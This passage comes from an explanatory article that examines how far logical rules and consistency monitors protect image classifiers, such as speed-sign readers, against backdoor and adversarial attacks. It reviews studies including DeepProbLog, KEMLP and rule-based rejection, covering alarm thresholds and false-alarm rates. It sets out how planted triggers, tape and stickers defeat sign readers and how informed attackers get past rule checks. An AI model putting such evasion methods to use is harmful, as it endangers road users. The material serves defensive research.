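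Reachability is also an average over places, but an attacker using tape can choose the place. In the map-error example, a trigger placed at random signs would get a false 45 accepted in 1% of cases. An attacker who knew which ten map entries were wrong could go to one of those signs, where the rules would accept the false 45. For a physical attack, a list of the places where a dangerous reading would pass is more useful than the percentage.

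### Testing the limit with planted backdoors

Corallo and colleagues tested these ideas on DeepProbLog, a system that connects a neural network to a logic program. The network assigns a probability to each concept. For each output, the program adds up the probabilities of all the concepts that lead to it. Suppose the network assigns a handwritten digit a 70% probability of being a 4 and a 30% probability of being a 9, and the known number to be added is 5. The program gives the sum 9 a probability of 70% and the sum 14 a probability of 30%. It gives 15 no probability, because no digit plus 5 makes 15.

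DeepProbLog can learn from the correct sums alone, without labels for the digits, because its training algorithm works out how the network's probabilities affected the answer and adjusts the weights accordingly. It enforces its rules as hard constraints on the output, whereas some other systems only add a penalty during training (Langeveld, 2025, *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*).

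DeepProbLog adds probabilities, so two concepts can in principle win together when neither would win alone. The averaging argument does not cover this case, but that makes no difference in the addition task, because only one digit can be added to a given number to produce a given sum.

The team compared DeepProbLog with plain networks that had the same image-processing layers, training data and training procedure. In place of the logic program, the plain networks had ordinary layers that could connect any image with any output. There were four tasks:

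- adding a known number to a handwritten digit;
- multiplying a handwritten digit by a known number;
- recognising an item of clothing, given a second item that must suit the same season and a different part of the body;
- choosing driving actions from a street scene, by way of 21 concepts such as whether there is an obstacle.

The team used four published backdoor attacks, each in a targeted and an untargeted version, for eight settings in total. The attacker altered 10% of the training examples but could not change the context or the rules. The team repeated each experiment with five random seeds, the starting values for the random choices in training.

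The table shows the average success rates of one of the attacks, BadNets, for a selection of targets.

| Task and target | Reachability | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: forward and stop | 0 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| Driving: forward | 1 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
| Multiplication: 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 0.605 | 0.994 | 0.588 |
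| Addition: 9 | 0.105 | 0.998 | 0.098 |

The plain network's 0.599 for the answer 13 is low, apparently because the backdoor failed in two of the five runs. Two of the other attacks reached about 0.89 on the same target. DeepProbLog stayed at zero against all of them.

The zeros are less informative than they look. DeepProbLog's program never derives "forward and stop", so no attack on the network could have produced it. The results for targets the rules allowed, such as "forward" or the answer 0, are more informative, and they show that the rules gave almost no protection in those cases.

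The driving task also shows how a missing rule can leave a target reachable. No scene in the original dataset called for "no action", meaning neither forward nor stop, but BadNets produced it in DeepProbLog with a success rate of 0.993. The rules forbade going forward and stopping at the same time but allowed the car to do neither. Adding a rule that required the car to go forward or stop would have lowered this target's reachability from 1 to 0. An engineer could have found the gap beforehand by listing the outputs that the rules accept and comparing them with those in the data.

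Reachability is an upper limit on an attack's success rate, so the actual rate can be much lower. WaNet, another of the attacks, had success rates between 0.465 and 0.585 on the three driving targets with a reachability of 1. The rules don't explain these low rates, because WaNet did about as badly against the plain network.

### How much the context matters

A T-shirt is compatible with four of the ten possible second items in the clothing task. If all ten were equally common, its reachability would be 0.4. The compatible items were more common in the test data, so the true figure was 0.605. BadNets achieved 0.588, which exceeds the limit a defender would have promised using the simple estimate. For speed limits, the calculation should therefore use the roads on which the cars actually drive, since delivery vans and long-distance lorries drive on different mixes of roads.

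When Corallo and colleagues broke some results down by context, they found that the T-shirt attack succeeded in at least 99.7% of cases when the second item was compatible and in none when it was not. An overall rate near 0.6 therefore reflected how often the second item was compatible, rather than a 60% chance on each attempt. The team apparently chose the second items to suit the clothing in the pictures, so image and context were not independent. The limit still holds because, as with speed limits, only the concept "T-shirt" can lead to the output "T-shirt".

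The addition results are harder to interpret because the reported success rates seem to include cases where the target is already the right answer, which the team's own formula leaves out. FTrojan, one of the four attacks, failed to plant a working backdoor in the arithmetic tasks, yet its reported success rate for the sum 9 was about 0.10, the share of cases in which 9 is the right answer. Its rates for the other targets match in the same way; for example, it scored 0.190 for the product 0, which is the right answer for 19 of the 100 possible pairs. Including these cases hardly affects the contrast between 0.000 and 0.997, but readers cannot tell from DeepProbLog's 0.098 for the sum 9 whether the attack had any effect.

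Breaking the rate down by known number does reveal the trigger's effect. If the trigger had done nothing, the rate would have been about 0.10 for every number. Instead it ranged from 0.003 for the number 0 to 0.303 for the number 4, so the network was detecting more than one false digit. The gains with some numbers cancelled the losses with others, so the average stayed at about 0.10, as expected from the averaging argument.

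### Attackers who want any error

The rules helped much less against untargeted attacks. In the addition task, BadNets had a success rate of 0.926 against DeepProbLog and 0.984 against the plain network. In the driving task, its success rate was slightly higher against DeepProbLog (0.957) than against the plain network (0.946).

The attack's false labels replaced each correct answer with the next one on the list. In the addition task, the network could learn to give these answers by reading a digit as one higher than it was whenever the trigger was present. The arithmetic was still correct for the misread digit, so the wrong sum broke no rule. An equivalent error on the road would be reading a speed limit sign for 35 as 40.

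Multiplication was the exception, with WaNet's untargeted success rate at 0.006 against DeepProbLog and 0.833 against the plain network. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs, which makes it harder to learn a false pattern that fits the rules. The choice of false labels probably matters more. For 6 × 4, for example, the attack changes the label from 24 to 25, but no digit times 4 makes 25. The network therefore had no consistent false digit to learn, and different false labels might have worked much better. The result is weak evidence that multiplication rules protect against untargeted attacks in general.

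### The trigger remains in the network

The network learned the trigger despite the rules, which blocked the false output only at the last step. Corallo and colleagues examined the numbers the network calculates for each image before it gives its probabilities. Images with the trigger formed a separate cluster, whether or not the attack succeeded. The cluster was visible even when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and it appeared earlier in DeepProbLog than in the plain network.

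This matters whenever the rules change. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the network read 50 mph. If the invented state raises its urban limit to 50, the rules will accept the false reading on urban streets, even though the network is unchanged. The same could happen if a developer reused the network in a country with different limits. An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that the network has no backdoor.

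Unlike DeepProbLog, a separate consistency check can flag every false 50 that it blocks, and a cluster of flags would give engineers a reason to inspect the network. DeepProbLog moves the blocked output's probability to the outputs that the rules allow and issues no warning. In the clothing task, for instance, it chooses the most probable compatible item, which may also be wrong. The attack success rate for one target does not count such errors.

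The experiments were also limited to tasks with a single image, so the attacker could not alter several inputs together. The attacker could falsify only the final answers in the training data, and Corallo and colleagues note that someone who could also falsify the concept labels might get past the rules with false concepts that are logically consistent.

Rules that act only during training offer even less certain protection. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested networks whose training loss included a penalty for breaking rules. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) trained a network to recognise attributes of animals, such as "big" or "swims". The attack tried to make the network report an impossible animal with hooves, flippers and the ability to fly. About 500 rules extracted from the data by a program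 made little difference. Only a set of about 300, which Hamar had filtered and partly checked by hand, clearly reduced the attack's success, and heavier poisoning overcame even this set.

Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, used photographs of faces and an attack that added the label "mustache". Logical rules significantly reduced the attack's success when some of the rules involved moustaches. Giving the penalty more weight could reduce it further, but this lowered accuracy.

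Both results agree with the idea behind reachability, since rules irrelevant to the target cannot block it. But the limit does not apply to these networks, because the penalty is used only during training. Nothing prevents the trained network from giving an output that breaks the rules.

### Earlier evidence from network traffic and phishing

Before anyone measured reachability, researchers had asked how far rules restrict attackers. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, studied models that detect attacks in network traffic and models that detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. These models work on tables of features, such as the type of connection or the number of bytes sent, and the features depend on each other. For example, TCP and UDP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and certain markers exist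 only in TCP, so a UDP record that contains one cannot be real.

These rules restrict the input, whereas the speed limit rules restrict the output. An attacker on a computer network has to produce traffic that obeys the network's rules, while an attacker on a road can alter the sign in any way that produces a reading the rules accept. The figures for network traffic therefore do not apply to road signs, but the way they changed over time is instructive.

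Sheatsley and colleagues had a program learn the rules from data. It began with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted each that a real record broke, which left 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for phishing. The team then altered records with a standard attack unconstrained by the rules, and up to 82% of the altered records broke at least one. When the team forced the altered records to obey the rules, the models regained up to 34% of their accuracy. In a separate test with rules learned only from training data, ordinary test records had a violation rate of 1.7% for network traffic and 0.45% for phishing.

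The team concluded that data with such rules is naturally harder to attack. However, they also built an attack that took the rules into account, and after ten steps no more than 10% of its records broke the rules. The 82% figure therefore applies to attackers who ignore the rules, just as the 62.5% catch rate applies to errors spread evenly across the labels.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) undermined the conclusion further by attacking a phishing detector under the same kind of learned rules. In that test, 87.6% of the altered records fooled the detector and obeyed every rule, compared with at most 60% in the 2021 study. The earlier rate was lower because those attacks had not made full use of what the rules allowed, not because the rules were stronger.

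Ben-Tov and colleagues also used data about a bank's customers to measure how much the rules excluded. Rules of the 2021 kind accepted 99.1% of the real records but rejected only 7.9% of the records the team had deliberately made impossible. A more expressive kind of rule rejected 75.1% of the impossible records and accepted 88.3% of the real ones. A stricter set rejected all the impossible records but accepted only 14.4% of the real ones, so it would be useless as an alarm. A low rate of false alarms can therefore mean either that the rules are accurate or that they exclude very little, and only a test with false data can show which.

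The choice of model matters too. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, tested five types of neural network under the same 360 rules on data about botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Every network stayed at least 95% accurate against an attack that used only gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the network's scores. When the researchers added a broader search, accuracy fell to 0% for one network and 40.8% for another, while two stayed at 95.3%. A longer search reduced two more networks to 0%. An engineer who had seen only the first attack might have thought the rules gave protection that they did not.

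Other researchers now build the rules into their attacks. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) describes altered inputs that break the rules as implausible or easy to detect, and presents an attack that accounts for the rules from the start. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that use tabular data, reports that tests without the rules overstate robustness and lead developers to choose worse defences.

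Obeying the written rules is not always enough for an attack to work. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) points out that altered network traffic can satisfy its constraints and yet be impossible to produce under the real network protocol. When Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn altered records into working web pages, they succeeded for at most about 55% of 11 phishing sites. Laboratory success rates may therefore overstate the danger in such fields. Road signs offer less of this protection because the attacker needs only a picture that the camera misreads, which McAfee achieved with a strip of tape.

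## Scoring an output against the rules and setting the alarm

The rules so far have accepted or rejected a single reading, but a network gives a probability to every label. A consistency check has to turn these probabilities into a violation score, which rises as the output moves away from what the rules allow. If the score exceeds a threshold, the check raises an alarm.

### Three ways to score a rule

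One example is the rule that a speed limit of 85 mph implies a motorway. Suppose the car has no map and the network estimates both the speed limit and the road type from the camera image, giving "limit 85" a probability of 0.9 and "motorway" a probability of 0.1.

The simplest score uses only the top labels. The program counts a label as true if its probability is at least 0.5 and as false otherwise, so "limit 85" is true, "motorway" is false, and the output breaks the rule. A violation scores 1 and anything else scores 0. This is quick and easy to explain, but probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would also score 1, even though both are so close to 0.5 that the network's output barely favors either answer for each label.

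The second score adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that break the rule. Two labels that can each be true or false give four combinations, and only "limit 85 without motorway" breaks this rule. If the two outputs are independent, its probability is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

Two outputs from the same picture are rarely independent, since glare or an attack can affect both. If we don't assume independence, the probability of a violation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. It is 0.8 if every case of "motorway" is also a case of "limit 85", and 0.9 if the two never occur together.

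The third score comes from fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. In the version named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, the truth of "if a then b" is min(1, 1 − a + b), which here is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. The violation is the remaining 0.8. In general,

violation = max(0, a − b),

so the rule counts as fully satisfied whenever "motorway" is at least as probable as "limit 85".

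For a simple rule like this one, Łukasiewicz logic always gives the lowest probability of violation that fits the two outputs. Two other common fuzzy logics give higher values if the program encodes "if a then b" as "not a, or b". Gödel logic gives 0.9, the highest probability that fits the outputs, and product logic gives 0.81, the probability if the outputs are independent. Choosing a fuzzy logic therefore means choosing an assumption about how the outputs are related.

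| Limit 85 | Motorway | Top labels only | Sum, if independent | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The middle rows show that the top labels leave out information. The simplest score is at its maximum with 0.6 and 0.4 and zero with 0.45 and 0.05, but both of the other scores are higher in the second case.

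The sum is easier to calculate for labels that exclude each other, as speed limits do. If the map lists the street as urban, the probability of breaking the invented state's urban cap is the total probability of all labels above 45 mph, which is 84.4% for the taped sign. When many labels can occur together, the sum takes a lot of computation because each extra label doubles the number of combinations. Fuzzy logic evaluates each rule separately, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules, but adding up the results counts one error twice if it breaks two rules.

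Fuzzy scores keep information that a yes-or-no test discards, but the benefit can be small. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) monitored two pedestrian detectors with the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They attached small models to the detectors' inner layers to locate eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. The monitor raised an alarm where these models found a body part but the detector had reported no person.

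The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of errors caught. At an alarm threshold of 0.5, switching from yes-or-no logic to Łukasiewicz logic raised F1 from 0.421 to 0.557 for a detector called EfficientDet D1. With the best threshold for each version, the scores were 0.749 and 0.752, so the threshold mattered far more than the logic.

Even at the best threshold, this one rule was not very informative about whole images. For the second detector, Mask R-CNN, the best F1 was between 0.455 and 0.466. If 27.7% of the images contained a serious miss, as the paper reports, a monitor that flagged every image would have had an F1 of 0.434.

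Product logic can also define "if a then b" as b divided by a, up to a maximum of 1. Schwalbe and colleagues found that formulas of this type did clearly worse than the others, producing many false alarms when both values were small. For example, if the network gives "limit 85" a probability of 2% and "motorway" 0.1%, the formula gives a violation of 0.95, although the network is almost certain that there is no such sign.

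### Rejecting pictures that break the rules

Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, built a complete rejection method on violation scores; a first version appeared in 2020. A multi-label classifier gives each label its own probability, so it can assign a picture both "cat" and "animal", or no label at all. Suppose the rules are that every cat is an animal and that every picture shows at least one of the listed things. An attack that makes a motorbike look like a cat without also raising the probability of "animal" breaks the first rule, and one that suppresses every label breaks the second.

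The method first converts each rule into a penalty with product logic. For "if v and z, then u", the penalty is v × z × (1 − u). For "limit 85 implies motorway", it is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, which is also the probability that the rule is broken if the two outputs are independent. The program multiplies each penalty by a weight and adds up the results to get the picture's violation score. Most weights were 1, but the team gave a weight of 10 to a rule about the main classes to push the network towards a decision, because a network could otherwise satisfy most "if … then" rules by reporting nothing.

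The network then trains on labelled and unlabelled pictures together, learning to match the labels where they exist and to keep the violation score low on all the pictures. Only 30% of the pictures had labels, and in two of the three datasets those pictures were missing most of their labels.

Training lowers the score on ordinary pictures but does not guarantee a low score on others. The method depends on this, because an altered picture that differs from the training pictures can make the network give inconsistent outputs. If the network obeyed the rules on every possible picture, the score would never rise and the alarm would detect nothing.

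The team then ran the network on ordinary pictures kept out of training, and set the threshold so that the method rejected at most about 10% of them. The method rejects any picture that scores above this threshold. It needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage over detectors that learn to recognise particular attacks.

Melacci and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

- Animals, about 8,300 photographs with 33 labels, and rules such as "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird";
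- CIFAR-100, 60,000 small pictures in 100 classes and 20 broader groups, with rules that link each class to its group;
- PASCAL-Part, about 10,100 photographs of objects and their parts, with rules such as "a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike".

The team compared the networks with rules to the same networks without them. On the first two datasets, they also compared them with neural rejection, which rejects pictures whose internal representation in the network lies far from those of the training pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one type of network under the team's own attack. The informed attacker had both the rules and the network. The uninformed attacker had neither and developed the attack on a substitute network.

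| Dataset and defence | No attack | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, no defence | 98.6 | 51.2 | 25.6 |
| Animals, rules in training only | 99.1 | 76.7 | 31.7 |
| Animals, rules in training and rejection | 93.2 | 98.3 | 60.7 |
| Animals, neural rejection | 98.6 | 91.0 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100, no defence | 59.4 | 48.4 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100, rules in training and rejection | 56.7 | 60.2 | 37.6 |
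| CIFAR-100, neural rejection | 59.7 | 58.0 | 36.5 |

The full method scored higher under the uninformed attack (98.3%) than on ordinary pictures (93.2%) because a rejected attack counts as correct, while a rejected ordinary picture counts as an error. A method that rejected everything would score 100% under attack and 0% without one, so the two scores are meaningful only together. On Animals, the protection lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about six percentage points.

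Against the informed attacker, accuracy on Animals fell from 98.3% to 60.7%, which was still much better than with no defence. With a large enough alteration, though, the informed attack always got past the alarm. On CIFAR-100, the method was barely better than neural rejection. The rules for that dataset only linked classes to groups, and an attack that raised the probability of a false class often raised the probability of its group too, so the outputs still agreed with each other.

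The informed attacker gained access to the network as well as the rules, so these figures do not show how much of the loss came from revealing the rules. An attack called APGD-CE, which had access to the network but ignored the rules, reduced accuracy on Animals to 66.6%, close to the 60.7% under the attack that used them. Against a network with only its last layer retrained, APGD-CE reduced accuracy to 47.8%, compared with 56.8% for the attack that used the rules. APGD-CE also searches more efficiently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the rules, but keeping them secret would probably have helped less than it appears from the table.

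Melacci and colleagues argue that attackers are unlikely to know the rules in many practical settings. That may be true of a private database, but Texas speed limits are public, so the informed column is the relevant one for road signs. Ben-Tov and colleagues' later attacks on phishing detectors support this caution. For multi-label classifiers, *MultiGuard* (2022) instead aimed for provable robustness, a guarantee that holds for any alteration up to a stated size, whatever the attacker knows.

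The method tolerated imperfect rules. Removing the rules about birds and mammals weakened it against uninformed attackers, but rejection still helped. Four false rules left most of the benefit intact, because the score adds up many rules and the sound ones outweighed the false ones. When nobody has written any rules, *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning* (Ciravegna, 2025) extracts them from a trained network by finding which constraints its outputs satisfy. Such rules can help explain a network, but they are a doubtful basis for an alarm, because they will allow any mistake the network always makes.

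### Weighted rules for street scenes

Rules can also suggest what an unclear object probably is. *Plants Don't Walk on the Street* (Adilova, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) tried this with probabilistic soft logic, which combines Łukasiewicz truth values with weighted rules. A network performed semantic segmentation, assigning a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. The rules were then used to infer whether each object was a pedestrian, a traffic sign or a traffic signal.

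According to one rule, an object that stands on a pavement close to a traffic signal is probably a pedestrian. Suppose "on a pavement" has a truth value of 0.9 and "close to a signal" has 0.8. In Łukasiewicz logic, the truth value of both conditions together is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. If "pedestrian" has a value of only 0.2, the violation is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The system squares this to get 0.25, multiplies it by the rule's weight and adds up the results for all the rules. It then finds the class values that make this total as small as possible and outputs them as a new classification. An engineer could also use the remaining total as an alarm score.

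The system learns the rules' weights from annotated pictures, which also tests the rules. Adilova and colleagues had expected that an object near a traffic sign would often be a pedestrian, but the learned weight for this rule was around 0.00001, so it had practically no effect.

Adilova and colleagues added artificial brightness, fog, frost and snow to pictures from A2D2, a driving dataset published by Audi. As these effects grew stronger, the network's scores fell sharply, while the rules' scores fell only slightly. Using the network's output as a starting point for the rules gave better results than the network alone. However, the outlines of the objects came from human annotations, which the artificial fog did not affect. A car in real fog has to find the outlines itself, so much of the apparent robustness may come from the annotations. The researchers acknowledge this simplification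 and call the study an initial one. They did not test deliberate attacks.

Later monitors worked without annotated outlines. The pedestrian monitor of Schwalbe and colleagues detected the body parts itself, and its results were more modest. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (2023) describes FuzzOD, a fuzzy-logic monitor for automated valet parking that compares the object detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion. When the researchers placed an unfamiliar object such as an animal in the scene, the detector usually failed to recognise it, but FuzzOD raised the risk level and the car stopped.

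### Alarms that come with a reason

An engineer can learn very little about what went wrong from a score of 0.81. Gilpin, in *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018), proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with. If a part cannot explain that behaviour, this is evidence that a part has failed or that someone has subverted it.

Gilpin's monitor checks short descriptions of a scene, such as "a mailbox crosses the street". A parser identifies the actor, the action and the object. The monitor then looks them up in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and matches the verb to one of a small set of basic actions. "Cross" is a kind of moving, which requires an actor that can move by itself. A mailbox cannot, so the monitor rejects the description and gives this as the reason. If the description continues "in a hurricane", the monitor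 accepts it, because a hurricane can push objects. Similarly, a speed limit monitor could report that the camera reads 85, that the map lists an urban street, and that urban streets have a maximum of 45. An engineer could then check each statement.

Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 explanations were from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.94. The monitor also judged all 24 driving test cases correctly, but these were every combination of four traffic-light states, three actions and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, which is a short enough list for rules to cover completely.

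The descriptions of scenes were a harder test. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), the monitor misjudged 18 of 100, apparently rejecting 10 of the 50 reasonable descriptions and accepting 8 of the 50 unreasonable ones. Most of the errors came from ConceptNet. For example, the monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" because ConceptNet listed a hamburger as food and food as an animal. The reasoning was valid and the explanation read smoothly, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that an alarm is correct. The thesis repeats a warning that human ratings can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

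In the thesis, Gilpin also tested a larger system that combines several monitors. The test data were correct labels from nuScenes, a driving dataset, with the label or size altered for about half the objects in each frame. The best version was correct on 93.5% of the objects, with false alarms on 4.8% of all objects and missed errors on 1.7%. Without the component that reconciles the monitors' explanations, accuracy was 85.6%.

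### Few alarms are real when attacks are rare

Half the objects in Gilpin's test were wrong, but most road signs are genuine. Suppose a fleet of cars makes a million sign readings, and 100 of them are of signs that an attacker has tampered with. If the check detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest, it gives 90 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

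If π is the share of readings that come from tampered signs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Better detection hardly helps. Even if the check caught all 100 tampered signs, the share would still be just under 2%. What matters is the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
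|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

The first row corresponds to the share of ordinary pictures that Melacci and colleagues allowed their method to reject. Gilpin's best system would do about as badly. It raised false alarms on roughly 9.6% of the correct objects, so on these million readings it would produce about 96,000 false alarms and 97 true ones. These results don't make the methods useless, but an alarm can look far more trustworthy on test data with many errors than it would be on the road.

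### Setting the threshold

An engineer should therefore begin with how many false alarms the car or the staff can handle. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a driver who passes 50 signs a day gets a false alarm about every four days. That may be tolerable if the car only shows a question mark, but not if it brakes. In the example above, there are about 56 false alarms for each true one, so the alarm is worthwhile only if missing a tampered sign does more than 56 times as much harm as a false alarm.

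The engineer next scores a large sample of genuine signs, including signs in snow, at roadworks and near borders. For a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on 100,000 signs, the engineer sorts the scores and places the threshold just below the 500th highest. This requires a graded score, because the threshold can't be tuned if every score is 0 or 1. The engineer then measures the detection rate on tampered signs, including signs altered by someone who knows the rules. Finally, the engineer checks the false-alarm rate on genuine signs that were not used to set the threshold.

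Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a large sample. If a check raises no false alarms on n independent signs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 signs with no false alarms. A hundred video frames of the same sign count as one sign, since they share the same dirt and map entry.

With a stricter threshold, the monitor misses more faulty images. When Schwalbe and colleagues set theirs high enough for 95% of the alarms on EfficientDet D1 to be real, the monitor caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

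### Honest errors and stale maps

The 5,000 false alarms in the example have ordinary causes. Suppose the network misreads 0.2% of genuine signs because of mud, glare or faded paint, and the map is out of date for another 0.3%. A map rule that flags every disagreement then produces 2,000 alarms from misread genuine signs and 3,000 from outdated map entries, compared with 90 from tampering. These rates are invented, but tampering would have to be very common to cause more alarms than the other two.

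Driving networks can break rules far more often than this without any attack. In the ROAD-R tests of Giunchiglia and colleagues, the share of predictions that broke a rule rose from just over 90% to 99% as the probability threshold for counting a label as true increased from 0.1 to 0.9. A higher threshold left more boxes without any label. One of the more accurate networks also broke more rules than a less accurate one.

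Errors in the training data also increase the number of flags. Because of faulty labels, the ROAD-R team dropped the rule that a vehicle cannot approach and move away at the same time. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) points out that any real application will have to include this rule. A network that has learned from those labels may then break it on ordinary roads.

Whether an accidental misreading counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the check. Of the 5,090 alarms, 90 are useful to someone searching for attackers, while 2,090, or 41%, are useful to someone who wants to know when the displayed limit is wrong, because a muddy sign read as 85 is as dangerous as a taped one. The second purpose usually matters more to a carmaker.

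Stale map entries remain a problem for both purposes, and a higher threshold does not solve it. On the street where the limit has dropped from 45 to 35 but the map still lists 45, a correct reading of the new sign with 99% confidence gets a violation score of 0.99. The taped sign, read as "limit 85" with 84.4% confidence, gets a lower score under the urban cap. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore silence the alarm about the tape and keep the one about the correct reading. Waiting for several frames would not help either, because the map is equally wrong in every frame.

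Separate thresholds for each rule work better, as Melacci and colleagues also suggest. The permitted-value rule and the urban cap seldom flag a correct reading, so their thresholds can be low enough to catch the taped sign. The map rule can have a higher threshold, or its flags can go to the people who maintain the map without alerting the driver. A single total would hide these differences between rules. On ordinary PASCAL-Part pictures, a network trained without rules had an average total of about 2.4, while completely violating one rule with a weight of 1 adds only 1.

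## Adding detectors that fail for different reasons

The rules so far compare a single label with a map or a list of legal values, so they miss any error consistent with both. Suppose stickers make a network classify a stop sign as "limit 45". The invented state permits 45 mph on urban streets, so if the map has no limit for that street, the label breaks no rule. An auxiliary detector, a second model that recognises a related property of the sign, can catch this error. If a shape detector detects an octagon, the two outputs conflict, because American speed limit signs are rectangular.

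Which errors come to light depends on the property:

| Property | A conflict it can reveal | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | an octagon labelled "limit 45" | a 35 sign read as 85 |
| Colour | a red sign labelled "limit 45" | a 35 sign read as 85 |
| Text | the digits 35 on a sign labelled "limit 85" | tape that changes how the digits look |
| Depth | a sign at exactly the same distance as the wall behind it | tape on a real sign |
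| Motion and time | a limit that changes as the car approaches | the same misreading in every frame |

Checking only one property of an object gives little protection. The Mobileye 630 PRO rejected signs of the wrong shape in the *MobilBye* tests, but it could still be fooled by signs of the right shape. For *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers projected traffic signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove towards it at about 25 km/h. The device accepted the signs, and the researchers concluded that it judged them by shape and ignored colour and context, so an attacker only had to get the shape right.

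### How KEMLP weighs the evidence

In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combined several detectors in a system called KEMLP. Its main model is the sign classifier to be protected. A rule connects each auxiliary detector to what the main model predicts, for example whether the picture shows a stop sign. A permissive rule goes from a property to the sign (if there is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign). A preventive rule goes from the sign to the property (if the sign is a stop sign, there must be an octagon). Both rules hold for American stop signs, but the rectangle of a speed limit sign supports only a preventive rule.

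KEMLP represents all this as a factor graph, a diagram that links uncertain quantities through the rules that involve them. The quantities are the main model's answer s₀, the detectors' answers and the final answer o, where 1 means "stop sign" and 0 means "something else". Each link is a factor, which equals 1 if its rule holds and 0 if it does not. The probability of a final answer o is proportional to

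exp( b(o) + w₀·T(o = s₀) + Σ w_i·T(s_i → o) + Σ w_j·T(o → s_j) ).

T equals 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over the permissive detectors and the second over the preventive ones. The w's are weights, and b(o) is a starting preference for each answer. The program calculates the expression for both answers, then divides each result by the sum of the two results.

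Many of the terms are the same for both answers and cancel out. What remains is a single score, with b now standing for the difference between the two starting preferences:

score = b ± w₀ + (weights of permissive detectors that find their property) − (weights of preventive detectors that do not find theirs).

The sign before w₀ is plus if the main model answers "stop sign" and minus if it doesn't. The probability of a stop sign is then 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). A permissive detector that finds no octagon adds nothing to the score, nor does a preventive detector that finds one, because in each case the detector's rule holds for both answers.

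Suppose b is 0, the main model has a weight of 2, and there is one octagon detector of each type, each with a weight of 3.

| Picture | Main model | Permissive | Preventive | Score | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with stickers, read as "limit 45" | −2 | +3 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Speed limit sign, read as "stop" | +2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Stop sign with stickers that also hide its outline | −2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 0.7% |

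In the first two rows, the detectors overrule a wrong answer. In the third, they make the final answer more confident and still wrong.

Gürel and colleagues trained two octagon detectors to make different mistakes. They heavily penalized the permissive detector for reporting an octagon that was not there, and the preventive detector for missing one that was. Each detector therefore contributes evidence mainly when its output is fairly likely to be correct.

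The system learns the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the correct answers in the training data most probable. Training on ordinary pictures would give the main model nearly all the influence, because it is almost always right. The team therefore reversed the main model's answer at random in a share β of the training examples. A larger β shifts weight to the detectors. This procedure relies on the assumption that an attack fools the main model but does not affect the detectors.

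The full system handled twelve types of German sign with nineteen models: the main classifier, eight preventive detectors for types of border, nine permissive detectors for borders and simple symbols, and one reader for the numbers 20, 50 and 120. Before a border detector ran, the GrabCut algorithm separated the sign from its background, and the program kept only the pixels along the edge. For the symbols and numbers, the program extracted the outlines of the shapes inside the sign.

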